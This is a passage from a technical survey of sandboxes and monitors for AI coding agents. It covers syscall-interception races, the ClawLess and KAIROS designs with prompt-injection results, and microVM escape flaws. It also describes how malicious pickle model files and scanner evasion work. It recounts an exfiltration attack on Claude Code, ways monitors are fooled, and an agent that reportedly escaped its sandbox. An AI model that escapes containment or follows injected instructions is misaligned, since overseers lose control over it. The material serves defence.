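Before Linux had these controls, researchers built their own by intercepting system calls. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, described his group's tool, Janus, as "a firewall that sits between an application and the operating system". A kernel module paused each sensitive call while a separate program compared it with a policy. The pause created a weakness, which would affect the spreadsheet script as follows:

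1. The script asks the kernel to open a file and gives the address in memory where the file's name begins.
2. The monitor reads the name, finds `sales/q3.xlsx`, and approves the call.
3. Another thread of the same script, running at the same time, replaces the name with that of the credentials file.
4. The kernel reads the name from memory and opens the credentials file.

The check was correct when the monitor made it, but the kernel acted on different data. The same thing can happen without any change to the name. If `q3.xlsx` is a symbolic link, the script can point the link at another file between the check and the use.

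*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that this was a practical problem by finding at least one such flaw in 16 of 23 security add-ons supplied with one interception toolkit. Add-ons that used only the call's number, or the kernel's own record of who was running the process, were safe because a program cannot change either by altering its own memory. Some flaws affected logs instead of permissions, so the log would mislead investigators by naming a different file from the one the program had used.

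Janus's developers responded by copying the arguments into kernel memory before checking them, which took about a quarter of the code in their kernel module. Copying stops a program from changing a file name after the check, but the program can still change where a link points. Seccomp avoids the problem by never following pointers, so it cannot check file names at all. Betts and colleagues would have preferred to filter file operations on Linux as they happened, but seccomp gave them no easy access to the path. Instead, Cursor finds the files it must hide and covers them with inaccessible copies before the agent starts, which is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox.

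The hooks in Linux Security Modules narrow the gap by checking later. The kernel copies the name once, follows any links, finds the file, and only then calls the hook, which decides whether the process may open it. The check and the use therefore apply to the same file. Landlock works this way, and so can an eBPF program that uses these hooks. An eBPF program that reads the file's name when the system call begins has the same weakness as Janus. Watson cautioned that built-in hooks don't eliminate such errors entirely, since the people who write them can still handle simultaneous events incorrectly.

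Garfinkel reported other mistakes that people still make. Janus stored its own record of which of a program's connections used TCP, but didn't account for a call that let a program swap one connection for another. Multiple people read the code over several years without finding the error. He concluded that a sandbox should read the current state from the kernel instead of keeping a copy. He also found that refusing a call can make a program more dangerous. Many programs start with administrator rights and then give them up, and some never check whether this worked. If a sandbox blocks the call that gives up the rights, such a program keeps running with full privileges. Garfinkel recommends ending the program in that case.

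Intercepting calls outside the kernel remains difficult. *Clair Obscur*, by Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou, examined recent tools that do this by rewriting a program's machine code, and found that they could not reliably catch every call and sometimes damaged the program they were monitoring.

### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research design that turns a formal policy into system-call checks. It assumes that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and will sooner or later read text that turns it malicious, so the policy must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

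The policy gives permissions on files, processes, connections and devices to three scopes, which from least to most trusted are the sandbox for outside scripts, the agent, and the monitor. One basic rule applies to every item *e*:

P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

A less trusted scope can never have a permission that a more trusted one lacks. Running a program seems to break this rule, because more trusted scopes should be less free to run unknown code. Lu and colleagues solve this by defining the permission in reverse, as "NoExecute". The agent has NoExecute on every script, so it cannot run any of them itself, but the sandbox does not have NoExecute and can run them with fewer rights. Another permission, "Visible", lets the agent refer to a credentials file without reading it.

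Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, the two-state rule from the spreadsheet example forbids sending data out once the agent has read a sensitive file.

A solver checks a proposed configuration against such rules before anything runs. If a developer gives the agent permission to execute a downloaded script, for example, the solver reports a violation. A compiler then translates the policy using a table that links each permission to system calls. In this table, `sendfile` needs Read permission on the source and Write permission on the destination. While the agent runs, an eBPF program identifies each system call and passes it to that call's small handler. An administrator can replace a handler without interrupting the agent. The agent runs on gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles most of its requests.

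ClawLess is weakest in the step from the policy to the running checks. The solver shows that the configuration obeys the rules, but not that the table is complete or that the handlers are correct. The checks run at a tracepoint where system calls begin, but an eBPF program there cannot make a call fail, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how a failed check stops the call in time. Checking a file's name at that point would also reopen the gap Watson described. Their example handler for `read` looks up the file's path in the monitor's own table, the kind of private copy that caused errors in Janus. They report no attack tests and no measurements of the false-block rate or overhead, so ClawLess is a useful way to write policies but not yet a tested defence.

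### KAIROS

ClawLess has to decide about each action immediately. KAIROS, the microVM monitor by Hempel and colleagues, can wait, because it treats an agent's actions as a transaction. The term comes from databases, where it means a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. KAIROS handles each action in up to four steps:

1. **Capture.** The agent's changes to files go into a separate layer, and the real files stay as they were.
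2. **Policy.** KAIROS refuses the action if a rule forbids it. It releases the action if values such as the destination come from a trusted source and the data may go there. It defers everything else.
3. **Waiting.** After a deferral, the agent carries on, and its later actions join the same group. If it sends a request that changes something on another server, KAIROS holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
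4. **Decision.** Before anything irreversible happens, a language model or a person reviews the group. KAIROS then applies the released changes, discards the refused ones and tells the agent what it refused.

The reviewer can release only actions that the policy deferred, so an attacker who deceives it still cannot override a rule. Hempel and colleagues report that, in tests with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, the policy released 83% of the agent's actions without the reviewer in ordinary runs and 72% under attack. The reviewer wrongly refused one action in all the ordinary runs. It increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

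On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Later steps often depended on an action KAIROS was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Against an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 52.4% to 8.8%. The remaining attacks worked when the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions and the reviewer treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised.

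Hempel and colleagues measured a delay of 1.9 milliseconds per file operation when repeatedly creating, writing, reading and deleting small files. They call this negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. It would also be negligible for the spreadsheet job, but a software build with 100,000 file operations would take about three minutes longer at that rate.

A larger reservation about the attack results is that the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so no files or network requests crossed the microVM's boundary. An adapter passed the name and arguments of each tool call to KAIROS, and the policy stated which argument was the destination. In real use, KAIROS receives only file operations and network requests. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a policy at that level can express only some of the rules that a tool-level policy can, which leaves more decisions to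 the reviewer. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the idea of postponing decisions than for the complete system.

### The sandboxes in coding agents

Most people meet these mechanisms through a coding agent. The table compares the usual settings of three agents on a user's own computer:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The user turns it on with `/sandbox` | On by default | Runs commands automatically inside the sandbox, unless the user chooses to approve each one |
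| Writable folders | The working folder | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected settings | The workspace, except protected settings |
| Network | Approved sites, through a proxy | Off | Off |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp |

The Linux designs are still changing. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used Landlock and seccomp in November 2025.

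Codex and Cursor protect some files inside the writable folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists as protected `.git`, which contains a project's version history and hooks, and `.codex`, which holds the agent's settings. Cursor's profile blocks changes to Git hooks and editor settings. Without these protections, a script could plant a hook without leaving its permitted folder, and the hook could later run outside the sandbox with all the user's access.

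Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools or computer use, in which Claude operates applications on the real desktop. Users can also exempt programs that don't work inside the sandbox, such as Docker. By design, if the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may retry the command without it. This normally requires the user's permission, and an administrator can switch the option off. Local sockets also need care, because Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole host.

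Code can also run before any sandbox or prompt applies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities of this kind, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In one, Claude Code ran a hook from a downloaded project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

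Codex asks for approval when a command needs to leave the sandbox, and users can write rules that let particular commands run outside it. One option turns off both the sandbox and the approvals, but OpenAI advises against using it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, allows connections to expected sites, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

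A sandbox works better if the agent is told about it. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked. After they changed the error message to name the restriction, and sometimes to suggest asking for permission, the agent recovered much more often. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found when ActPlane included reasons with its refusals.

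### What fewer prompts mean for safety

The companies promote these sandboxes mainly as a way to interrupt users less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox.

Reducing the number of permission prompts can improve safety because people pay less attention when there are many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. Suppose an agent without a sandbox asks for permission 100 times in a day, and two of the requests are harmful attempts to send data out. If a sandbox cut the prompts by 84%, the user would see 16. If both harmful requests still needed approval, they would be two of 16 instead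 of two of 100, and the user would have more time to check each one.

The sandbox also limits the damage when the user approves or even requests a harmful action. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the theft.

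But these percentages measure how often users are interrupted, not how safe they are. Switching off both the sandbox and the approvals would reduce prompts by 100%. Neither company reports how many attacks its sandbox stopped, how many harmful requests users approved with and without it, or how many tasks failed because of it. Anthropic's 84% comes from its own employees, who may work differently from other users. Cursor's makers don't say whether the two groups in their comparison had similar tasks, and people may choose the sandbox for simpler work. The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests from a coding agent are probably legitimate.

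Fewer prompts can also mean less protection. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a sandboxed command can change or delete files in the working folder without approval, although the same change through a file-editing tool might need it. An agent working inside the `sales` folder might now delete it without the prompt that was once required, and the statistics would record this as one fewer prompt. Users who choose this mode need a backup or version history that the agent cannot change.

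## Giving the code its own kernel or virtual machine

Landlock, seccomp and namespaces are part of the host's kernel, so a script that exploits a flaw in that kernel can get past all of them. An operator can reduce this risk by putting a second kernel between the script and the host.

### The weak point of containers

A container runs a program with its own libraries in its own namespaces, usually with a system-call filter and limits on memory and processor time. But if the spreadsheet script opened `q3.xlsx` inside a container, the system call would still go to the kernel that serves the rest of the laptop. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative from Google, write that such a program is "only one system call away from host compromise". A seccomp filter on system calls helps, but a filter that works for most programs must leave most of the kernel exposed.

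*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted about 3,500 vulnerabilities published in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, and 11 in the five sandboxing engines it studied. Most of the 3,500 are probably minor or in code that a container can't reach. But one serious flaw in the reachable part exposes the host and every other container on it.

### gVisor: a kernel written as an ordinary program

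gVisor's main component, the Sentry, does the work of a kernel but runs as an ordinary program. Its developers rewrote Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The spreadsheet script would read its file like this:

1. The script makes a system call to open `q3.xlsx`, and gVisor intercepts it before the host's kernel carries it out.
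2. The Sentry asks the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access, for the file.
3. The Gofer opens the file, provided that the operator has shared its folder with the sandbox, and returns a handle.
4. The Sentry reads the data through the handle with a system call of its own and passes the data to the script.

The Sentry handles some calls without involving the host. For example, it looks up the script's process number in its own table. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no system call passes straight through, so the script can't choose the exact arguments that the host's kernel receives. An attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The Sentry also runs under a strict seccomp filter.

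Programs running in gVisor can use only the Linux features that its developers have rewritten, which limits compatibility. Programs that need io_uring, the shared queue that seccomp cannot check, receive an error. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox for agents, reports that gVisor also causes compatibility and speed problems for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls.

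gVisor protects the kernel, not the files the operator shares. If the operator shared the whole home directory, the script could read the credentials file through the Gofer as easily as the spreadsheet. The file and network rules are therefore still necessary.

### Firecracker: a real kernel behind a hardware boundary

A virtual machine gives the script its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest's code runs directly on the processor until it needs something from outside the virtual machine. The processor then stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. A second program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as a disk and a network card.

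AWS released Firecracker, a monitor for microVMs. Each microVM needs its own kernel and disk image, and by default gets one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory. When the script opens `q3.xlsx`, the guest kernel handles the call. The host is involved only if the guest kernel needs data from its virtual disk, which Firecracker reads from the disk image. The laptop's credentials file has no path inside the guest unless someone copies it there.

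Firecracker emulates few devices, because a hostile guest can attack the code behind each one. iximiuz Labs' *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* describes a helper program that confines Firecracker itself with namespaces, resource limits and seccomp, so an attacker who takes over Firecracker is still inside a sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses Firecracker partly because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine, and partly because the host can limit the guest to a few chosen communication channels.

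It is tempting to treat the hardware boundary as the end of the matter, but gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure. Imitating a device can take more complicated code than handling a system call. KVM's record in 2026 supports them:

- **Januscape**, a flaw that lets a guest attack its host, affected both Intel and AMD processors, as Krčmář, in *Januscape*, reported.
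- **Zapscape** had been in KVM since 2020. According to Fikar, in *Zapscape*, an administrator inside a guest could take over the whole host.
- **PwnEscape** also let attackers out of KVM guests. Linux's developers had patched it by 19 October, as Cimpanu (2026), in *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability*, reported.
- **CVE-2026-99312** let researchers read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside a guest, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

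The last flaw affects AMD hosts with nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reported on 21 November that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix, but that one setting removed the vulnerability in the meantime. iximiuz Labs switched off nested virtualization entirely and suspended its Firecracker course, which depends on it. Companies that run microVMs inside a rented virtual machine also need nested virtualization. gVisor's default mode doesn't need virtualization support.

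### Five products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five sandbox products on the same server, left each at its default settings, and compared them on six measures. These were the attack surface of the host, leaks of information about the host, the extra Linux protections an operator can add, published vulnerabilities, speed of updates, and fuzzing, which means testing software with large numbers of generated inputs. The table gives results from three of the measures, with two columns for the attack surface:

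| Product and engine | Distinct host system calls | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Escape flaws published in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, microVM) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker, microVM) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun, microVM) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc, container) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

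The first column counts the different system calls that the isolating layer made to the host during the heavier of two workloads, which started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries 100 times. The microVM products needed few different calls because their guest kernels handled most requests. In the container, Python's own calls went to the host.

These are the calls the researchers observed, and an attacker may be able to make many more. Firecracker's seccomp filter allows 55 system calls and gVisor's allows 84, whatever the workload. The monitor in microsandbox used only 25, but it has no filter, so an attacker who took it over could try more of the host kernel's system calls than one who took over gVisor's Sentry.

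The second column seems to support a different conclusion. Each of the 14 features, including io_uring and access to `/dev/kvm` (the device file for creating virtual machines), has been involved in past attacks. A feature is reachable if a kernel passes the script's request to the code responsible for that feature instead of refusing it. To exploit the feature, an attacker also needs an unfixed flaw in that code and a way around any remaining restrictions, so being able to reach io_uring on a fully patched kernel may not help the attacker.

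The risk also depends on whose kernel the script reaches. Daytona and microsandbox both score 11, but Daytona's 11 features are in the host's kernel, where a successful exploit compromises the host. In microsandbox, a guest kernel handles the requests, so an attacker would control the guest but still have to escape from it. E2B's lower score probably reflects its guest's kernel build and the limited rights of its default user more than Firecracker's filter, which is the study's explanation. That filter restricts Firecracker, not the programs inside the guest.

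Two of the scores depend heavily on how the products were set up. arrakis lets programs in the guest open `/dev/kvm`, and three harmless queries to it returned real answers, so a hostile script could probably start its own virtual machine, although the researchers didn't try. Daytona runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual seccomp filter. An ordinary Docker container would probably expose fewer features.

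The counts of escape flaws also need careful interpretation. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, yet it had two such flaws in 2026, one in the code for a virtual device and one in its jailer. Nobody had published a complete takeover of a host through either. libkrun's zero is the least informative number in the table, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or independent study of libkrun, so it may have flaws that nobody has found.

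The column leaves out KVM because the study includes KVM's flaws in the Linux kernel's 3,500. According to the study, a flaw in the host's kernel lets code out of a microVM only if the monitor has a flaw too. The KVM escapes published after the study contradict this. A guest interacts with KVM directly, so an attacker may not need a flaw in the monitor.

### Why there is no overall ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the measures into one score, because operators face different problems and fix them in different ways. Daytona received security fixes promptly but prevented operators from adding five of seven further Linux protections. Operators of arrakis could add every protection the test server supported, but it received fixes late. An average score would make both look mediocre without showing what each operator has to do.

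They instead judge how well each product resists escape, hides details of the host, accepts extra protections and passes on fixes. No product did well on all four, and only gVisor passed on resisting escape without reservations. They had not yet tested how the products handle network rules and secrets, and those results could reverse a ranking.

Despite this rule, the study calls gVisor's security the strongest on five of the six measures. Its results don't support that, since all three microVM products leaked less information about the host and accepted more of the extra protections. The tests also cover only one operator running untrusted code on its own hardware, not attacks by one customer on another.

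### How far products lag behind fixes

Developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc usually publish a vulnerability and its fix on the same day. But a sandbox product normally specifies, or pins, one version of its engine, and users stay on that version until the product's developers change it. The age of these pins ranged from 0 to more than 471 days:

| Product | Engine version in May 2026 | Missing fixes |
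|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Current | None |
| Daytona | Current, through Docker | None |
| microsandbox | Updated every one to three months | None published |
| E2B, self-hosted | Unchanged for 399 days | At least one, available for 44 days |
| arrakis | Unchanged for more than 471 days, during which 12 new versions appeared | Two, available for 90 and 7 days |

The 471 days are the time since arrakis last changed its engine version. Its users had been exposed to a published flaw for up to 90 days, which is the more useful figure for judging risk. The strength of a product's boundary did not predict how long it delayed updates, since the container product was up to date and two of the three microVM products were not.

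gVisor's developers work differently. They shipped the fixes for four recent vulnerabilities between 165 and 458 days before the vulnerabilities received public numbers. Operators who always install the latest version benefit from this. Those who wait for an announcement could stay exposed for more than a year, while anyone who reads the public code changes might work out the flaw.

An operator can check a self-hosted product in five steps:

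1. **Find the engine's version.** The product's own version number is not enough. Commands such as `firecracker --version` and `runc --version` report the engine's version if the operator runs them on the copy the product uses. The source code may also contain the pin, which arrakis sets in its installation script.
2. **Find the first fixed version.** The engine's security advisories list it. For CVE-2026-5747, one of Firecracker's two escape flaws, it is 1.14.4 or 1.15.1, depending on the series.
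3. **Compare the two.** E2B's default was based on 1.14.1, so it predated the fix. Firecracker's developers released the fix on 7 April 2026, 44 days before the check on 21 May.
4. **Look for a backport.** A vendor may have added the fix to an older version. E2B builds its own variants of Firecracker, so the version number alone can't settle the question. The researchers found no sign of this fix in E2B's newer builds either.
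5. **Check both kernels.** The command `uname -r` gives the kernel version on the host and, separately, in the guest. On an AMD host, the file `/sys/module/kvm_amd/parameters/nested` shows whether nested virtualization is on.

Which fixes an operator gets can depend on how they install runc. Daytona's instructions use Docker's own packages, which include a current runc. An operator who installed runc from Ubuntu's archive instead would miss three fixes that Ubuntu's maintainers judged too intrusive to add to that release. With a hosted service, the operator has to ask the provider which version it runs. E2B doesn't publish the engine version of its cloud service.

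### SideKernel: a microVM for coding agents on Macs

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, so it can't run directly on a Mac. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for Claude Code built on Apple's Virtualization framework, the macOS programming interface for virtual machines. The sandbox starts a small Linux kernel with Ubuntu's files, and a program inside the virtual machine connects it to the user's folder and terminal. Each session gets a new microVM, but the user can save installed packages and settings for later sessions.

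Prasakis designed SideKernel around a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 were running them in a sandbox. Another 35 had never done so, and most of those had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were having to set everything up again (8), network problems (8) and awkward file sharing (7). Only four complained about speed. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxes are probably rarer among developers in general.

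SideKernel automatically gives the agent access to the current folder. The agent can request another file with a command, and the user approves the request outside the sandbox. Claude's login stays on the Mac, where a proxy adds it to the agent's requests. If a program in the guest starts a web server, the Mac can reach it without any setup.

Some of this convenience weakens the boundary. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and a hostile program can offer a malicious service to the Mac. The credentials file stays outside the sandbox if the user starts SideKernel in the `sales` folder, but starting it in the home directory puts the file inside with the agent, where the hardware boundary doesn't protect it. A switch blocks all network traffic except to Anthropic's service, but users cannot yet allow other sites while it is on.

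SideKernel and Docker's sandbox for agents each passed 19 of 23 feature tests, while three other microVM sandboxes passed 12 each. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and a pass means only that a feature exists, not that people find it easy to use. All five sandboxes failed a file-sharing test because programs in the guest were not notified when someone edited a file on the Mac. As a result, a tool that rebuilds a web page after every edit might not react.

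The microVM also has drawbacks that a Seatbelt profile avoids. The guest runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test native Mac applications. Prasakis doesn't report start-up times or memory use, and nobody has formally reviewed the code's security.

### Start-up time and overhead

With Firecracker, a microVM with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a specially tuned kernel starts its first program at most 125 milliseconds after the start command. Starting Firecracker itself typically adds about 12 milliseconds. Firecracker's own threads use at most 5 MiB of memory per microVM, so a server with 100 such microVMs would need up to 500 MiB for Firecracker and up to 25 GiB for the guests.

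gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* promises start-up "in milliseconds" but gives no exact figure. gVisor has no guest kernel to boot, and it returns unused memory to the host. Its overhead comes while the code runs. In a system for healthcare agents, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports about 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new TCP connection and an overhead of 20% to 40% when reading files from start to finish. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the network delay. A job that reads large files all day would suffer more.

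A startup time of 137 milliseconds matters more the more often the agent has to wait for a new microVM. *Sandlock* puts a typical short Python run at 50 milliseconds, so a new microVM could take almost three times as long to start as the script takes to finish. If an agent runs 200 commands, starting a new microVM for each adds about 27 seconds. Using one microVM for the whole task adds only 0.14 seconds, but a hostile command could then interfere with later commands in the same task, though not with other tasks.

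Boot time also leaves out the wait for software. A script that uses a data-analysis library needs a sandbox with that library installed, and a busy service may have to fetch the disk image or a saved starting state from remote storage. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that prepares such starting states for code it has never run. In tests on 15,000 scripts, the system reduced start-up time and total running time. Operators can therefore compare products better by measuring the time from the agent's request to the script's first result.

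### Choosing an option

A Seatbelt or Landlock rule is enough for the spreadsheet job, without a second kernel, if the only worry is that a hidden instruction makes the script upload the credentials file. A second kernel becomes worthwhile when the code might attack the operating system itself, for example because it comes from strangers or the model driving it is good at finding vulnerabilities. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that exploited a chain of flaws in July 2026 to escape its sandbox and reach the internet. A microVM may not be enough to contain code that capable on a machine that also holds valuable data.

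gVisor supports graphics processors by relaying requests to the driver in the host's kernel, which exposes more of the host to the script. Firecracker suits them poorly because, as *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* explains, its design leaves out most virtual hardware.

| Option | Threat it suits | Start-up | Graphics processor | Local files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock, Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Mistakes and injected commands that misuse ordinary access | Shortest | Possible if the rules allow the driver | Direct access to permitted paths |
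| Ordinary container | The same, for code that needs its own set of libraries | Short once the image is on the machine | Through the host's driver | Shared folders |
| gVisor | Unknown code that might attack the host's kernel | Milliseconds | Supported, but exposes the host's driver | Shared folders, with slower reading |
| Firecracker microVM | Hostile code on a Linux server with current KVM fixes | About 0.14 seconds, plus any wait for images | Poor fit | Copies on a virtual disk |
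| SideKernel or a similar microVM on a Mac | A coding agent that might turn hostile | No figure published for SideKernel | Not part of SideKernel's design | Shared project folder, without notice of edits |
| Separate computer without valuable data | Code that might break out of a virtual machine | None if it is already running | Full access to its own card | Only the files someone copies to it |

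## Protecting the model's files, weights and credentials

A model's files deserve as much suspicion as the code it writes, because some of them run code when a program opens them. Suppose the company with the sales spreadsheet stops renting a model and downloads an open model to run on its own server. It now has files from strangers, weights it may have trained further on private data, and more keys to protect.

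### Model files that run code

Many Python programs save their data in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them one at a time. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe the steps that make this dangerous:

1. One instruction imports a function by name from any library on the machine.
2. Other instructions supply the function's arguments.
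3. A further instruction calls the function and keeps the result as part of the object.

A harmless model file might use these steps to call the function that rebuilds an array of weights, while a malicious file calls a function that runs operating-system commands. Python makes the call while loading the file, before the model runs, and the function has all the access of the user who loaded it.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) report scanning 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. One was presented as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was 10 kilobytes. It opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. People had downloaded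 it 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case's tool found it.

### Safetensors and restricted loading

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions, so a file cannot make the loader call a function. The file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the code that turns them into a working model comes from a library the user has already installed.

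This protection covers only the safetensors file. The same download may include Python scripts, which are as dangerous as any other unknown code if the user lets a library run them. A format that avoids pickle can still be unsafe. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, stores a graph of operations, and published attacks have used legitimate operations in such graphs to leak files and open a shell.

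Pickle also remains too common to refuse outright. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company can convert such a model to safetensors, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises checking that the converted model performs as well as the original.

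PyTorch, the library behind most of these files, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`. It still follows pickle instructions, but allows only a fixed list of functions needed to rebuild weights, and stops with an error if the file names any other. The mode became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Users previously had to turn it on themselves, so the change protects those who don't know about pickle. Turning it on in an older version is not enough, because a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a file run code even in restricted mode until version 2.6 fixed it.

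A restricted loader also refuses some harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader, works out which functions each machine-learning library needs and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in its test set but refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. The refused models included 36 of the 51 tested from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Many of these use `getattr`, a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. If PyTorch refuses to load a model, the user can turn off the restriction with a single option, and an attacker can recommend doing so in the installation notes.

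### What model scanners catch and miss

Model scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Like the code scanners that check an agent's programs, most of them look for known dangerous functions. Ali and Case compared four of these scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs the model and records what it does:

| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 in the PickleBall set | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Malicious models caught, of the 41 on Hugging Face |
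|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on the recent uploads than on the older test set. Their lists lacked functions that the newer attacks used, such as ones that connect to mail servers, and the two tools could not unpack some compressed formats. Fickling's first two results mostly reflect its failure to read PyTorch's archive files.

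ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because the 41 models are the ones ModelShield found. Ali and Case ran a fairer check on 10,000 models by inspecting all 565 files that at least one of the four scanners flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their hidden code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

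In the check, someone also had to examine 557 false alarms to find eight malicious models, about 70 for each. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and Qin and colleagues found that all 21 files the site had labelled "unsafe" in their sample were harmless. Users may pay less attention to warnings that are often wrong, as they do with frequent permission prompts.

ModelShield avoids most false alarms by checking a model's behavior. It wraps the functions that load and run a model to identify which system calls the model caused, and records those calls with eBPF. It then compares them with 195 patterns, such as opening a private key, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending a similar amount of data. But it can detect only what happens during the test. Of its 37 misses in the PickleBall set, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these only printed text. Nine others needed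 Windows or software packages that were missing. An attacker could also evade it with code that waits for a particular date or input.

In 19 of the 41 malicious models, the hidden code ran only when the model was in use, so testing only the loading step would miss it. ModelShield therefore runs each model on a made-up input, such as a random image. Its analysis takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model, compared with about 2.4 seconds for ModelScan or ModelAudit.

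DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, simulates a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. A language model then judges how the file would use each suspicious function. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in the team's benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The team built both the scanner and the benchmark, so DITTO may do worse on new attacks. Even at 0.7%, scanning 10,000 models, eight of them malicious, would produce about 70 false alarms.

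The company's safety shouldn't depend on any of these verdicts. If a model comes only as a pickle file and restricted loading refuses it, an administrator can load it in a disposable virtual machine with no keys and no network access, save the weights as safetensors and discard the machine. The fake language model could not have connected to its attacker from that machine. Hostile code may still have run on the machine that produced the converted file, but the file can contain only numbers and labels.

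### The agent inside or outside the sandbox

A company can run the whole agent in a sandbox with the code it executes, or keep the agent outside and have the harness send only the model's commands into the sandbox. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls the second arrangement an external sandbox. The sandbox is external to the agent, not necessarily to the machine, so the two can run on the same laptop.

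Willison published three prototypes that coding agents can use interchangeably. In the simplest, a small Linux system runs inside an emulator compiled to WebAssembly. The agent sends each command to a server on the user's laptop, which runs it in the Linux system and returns the output. Commands can reach only the folders the user shares, and they have no network access unless the user adds a proxy with a list of permitted sites. Willison kept the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside it can modify itself and its surroundings, and because a boundary around the commands alone is easier to audit.

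The two arrangements expose different things:

| | Agent inside the sandbox | Agent outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
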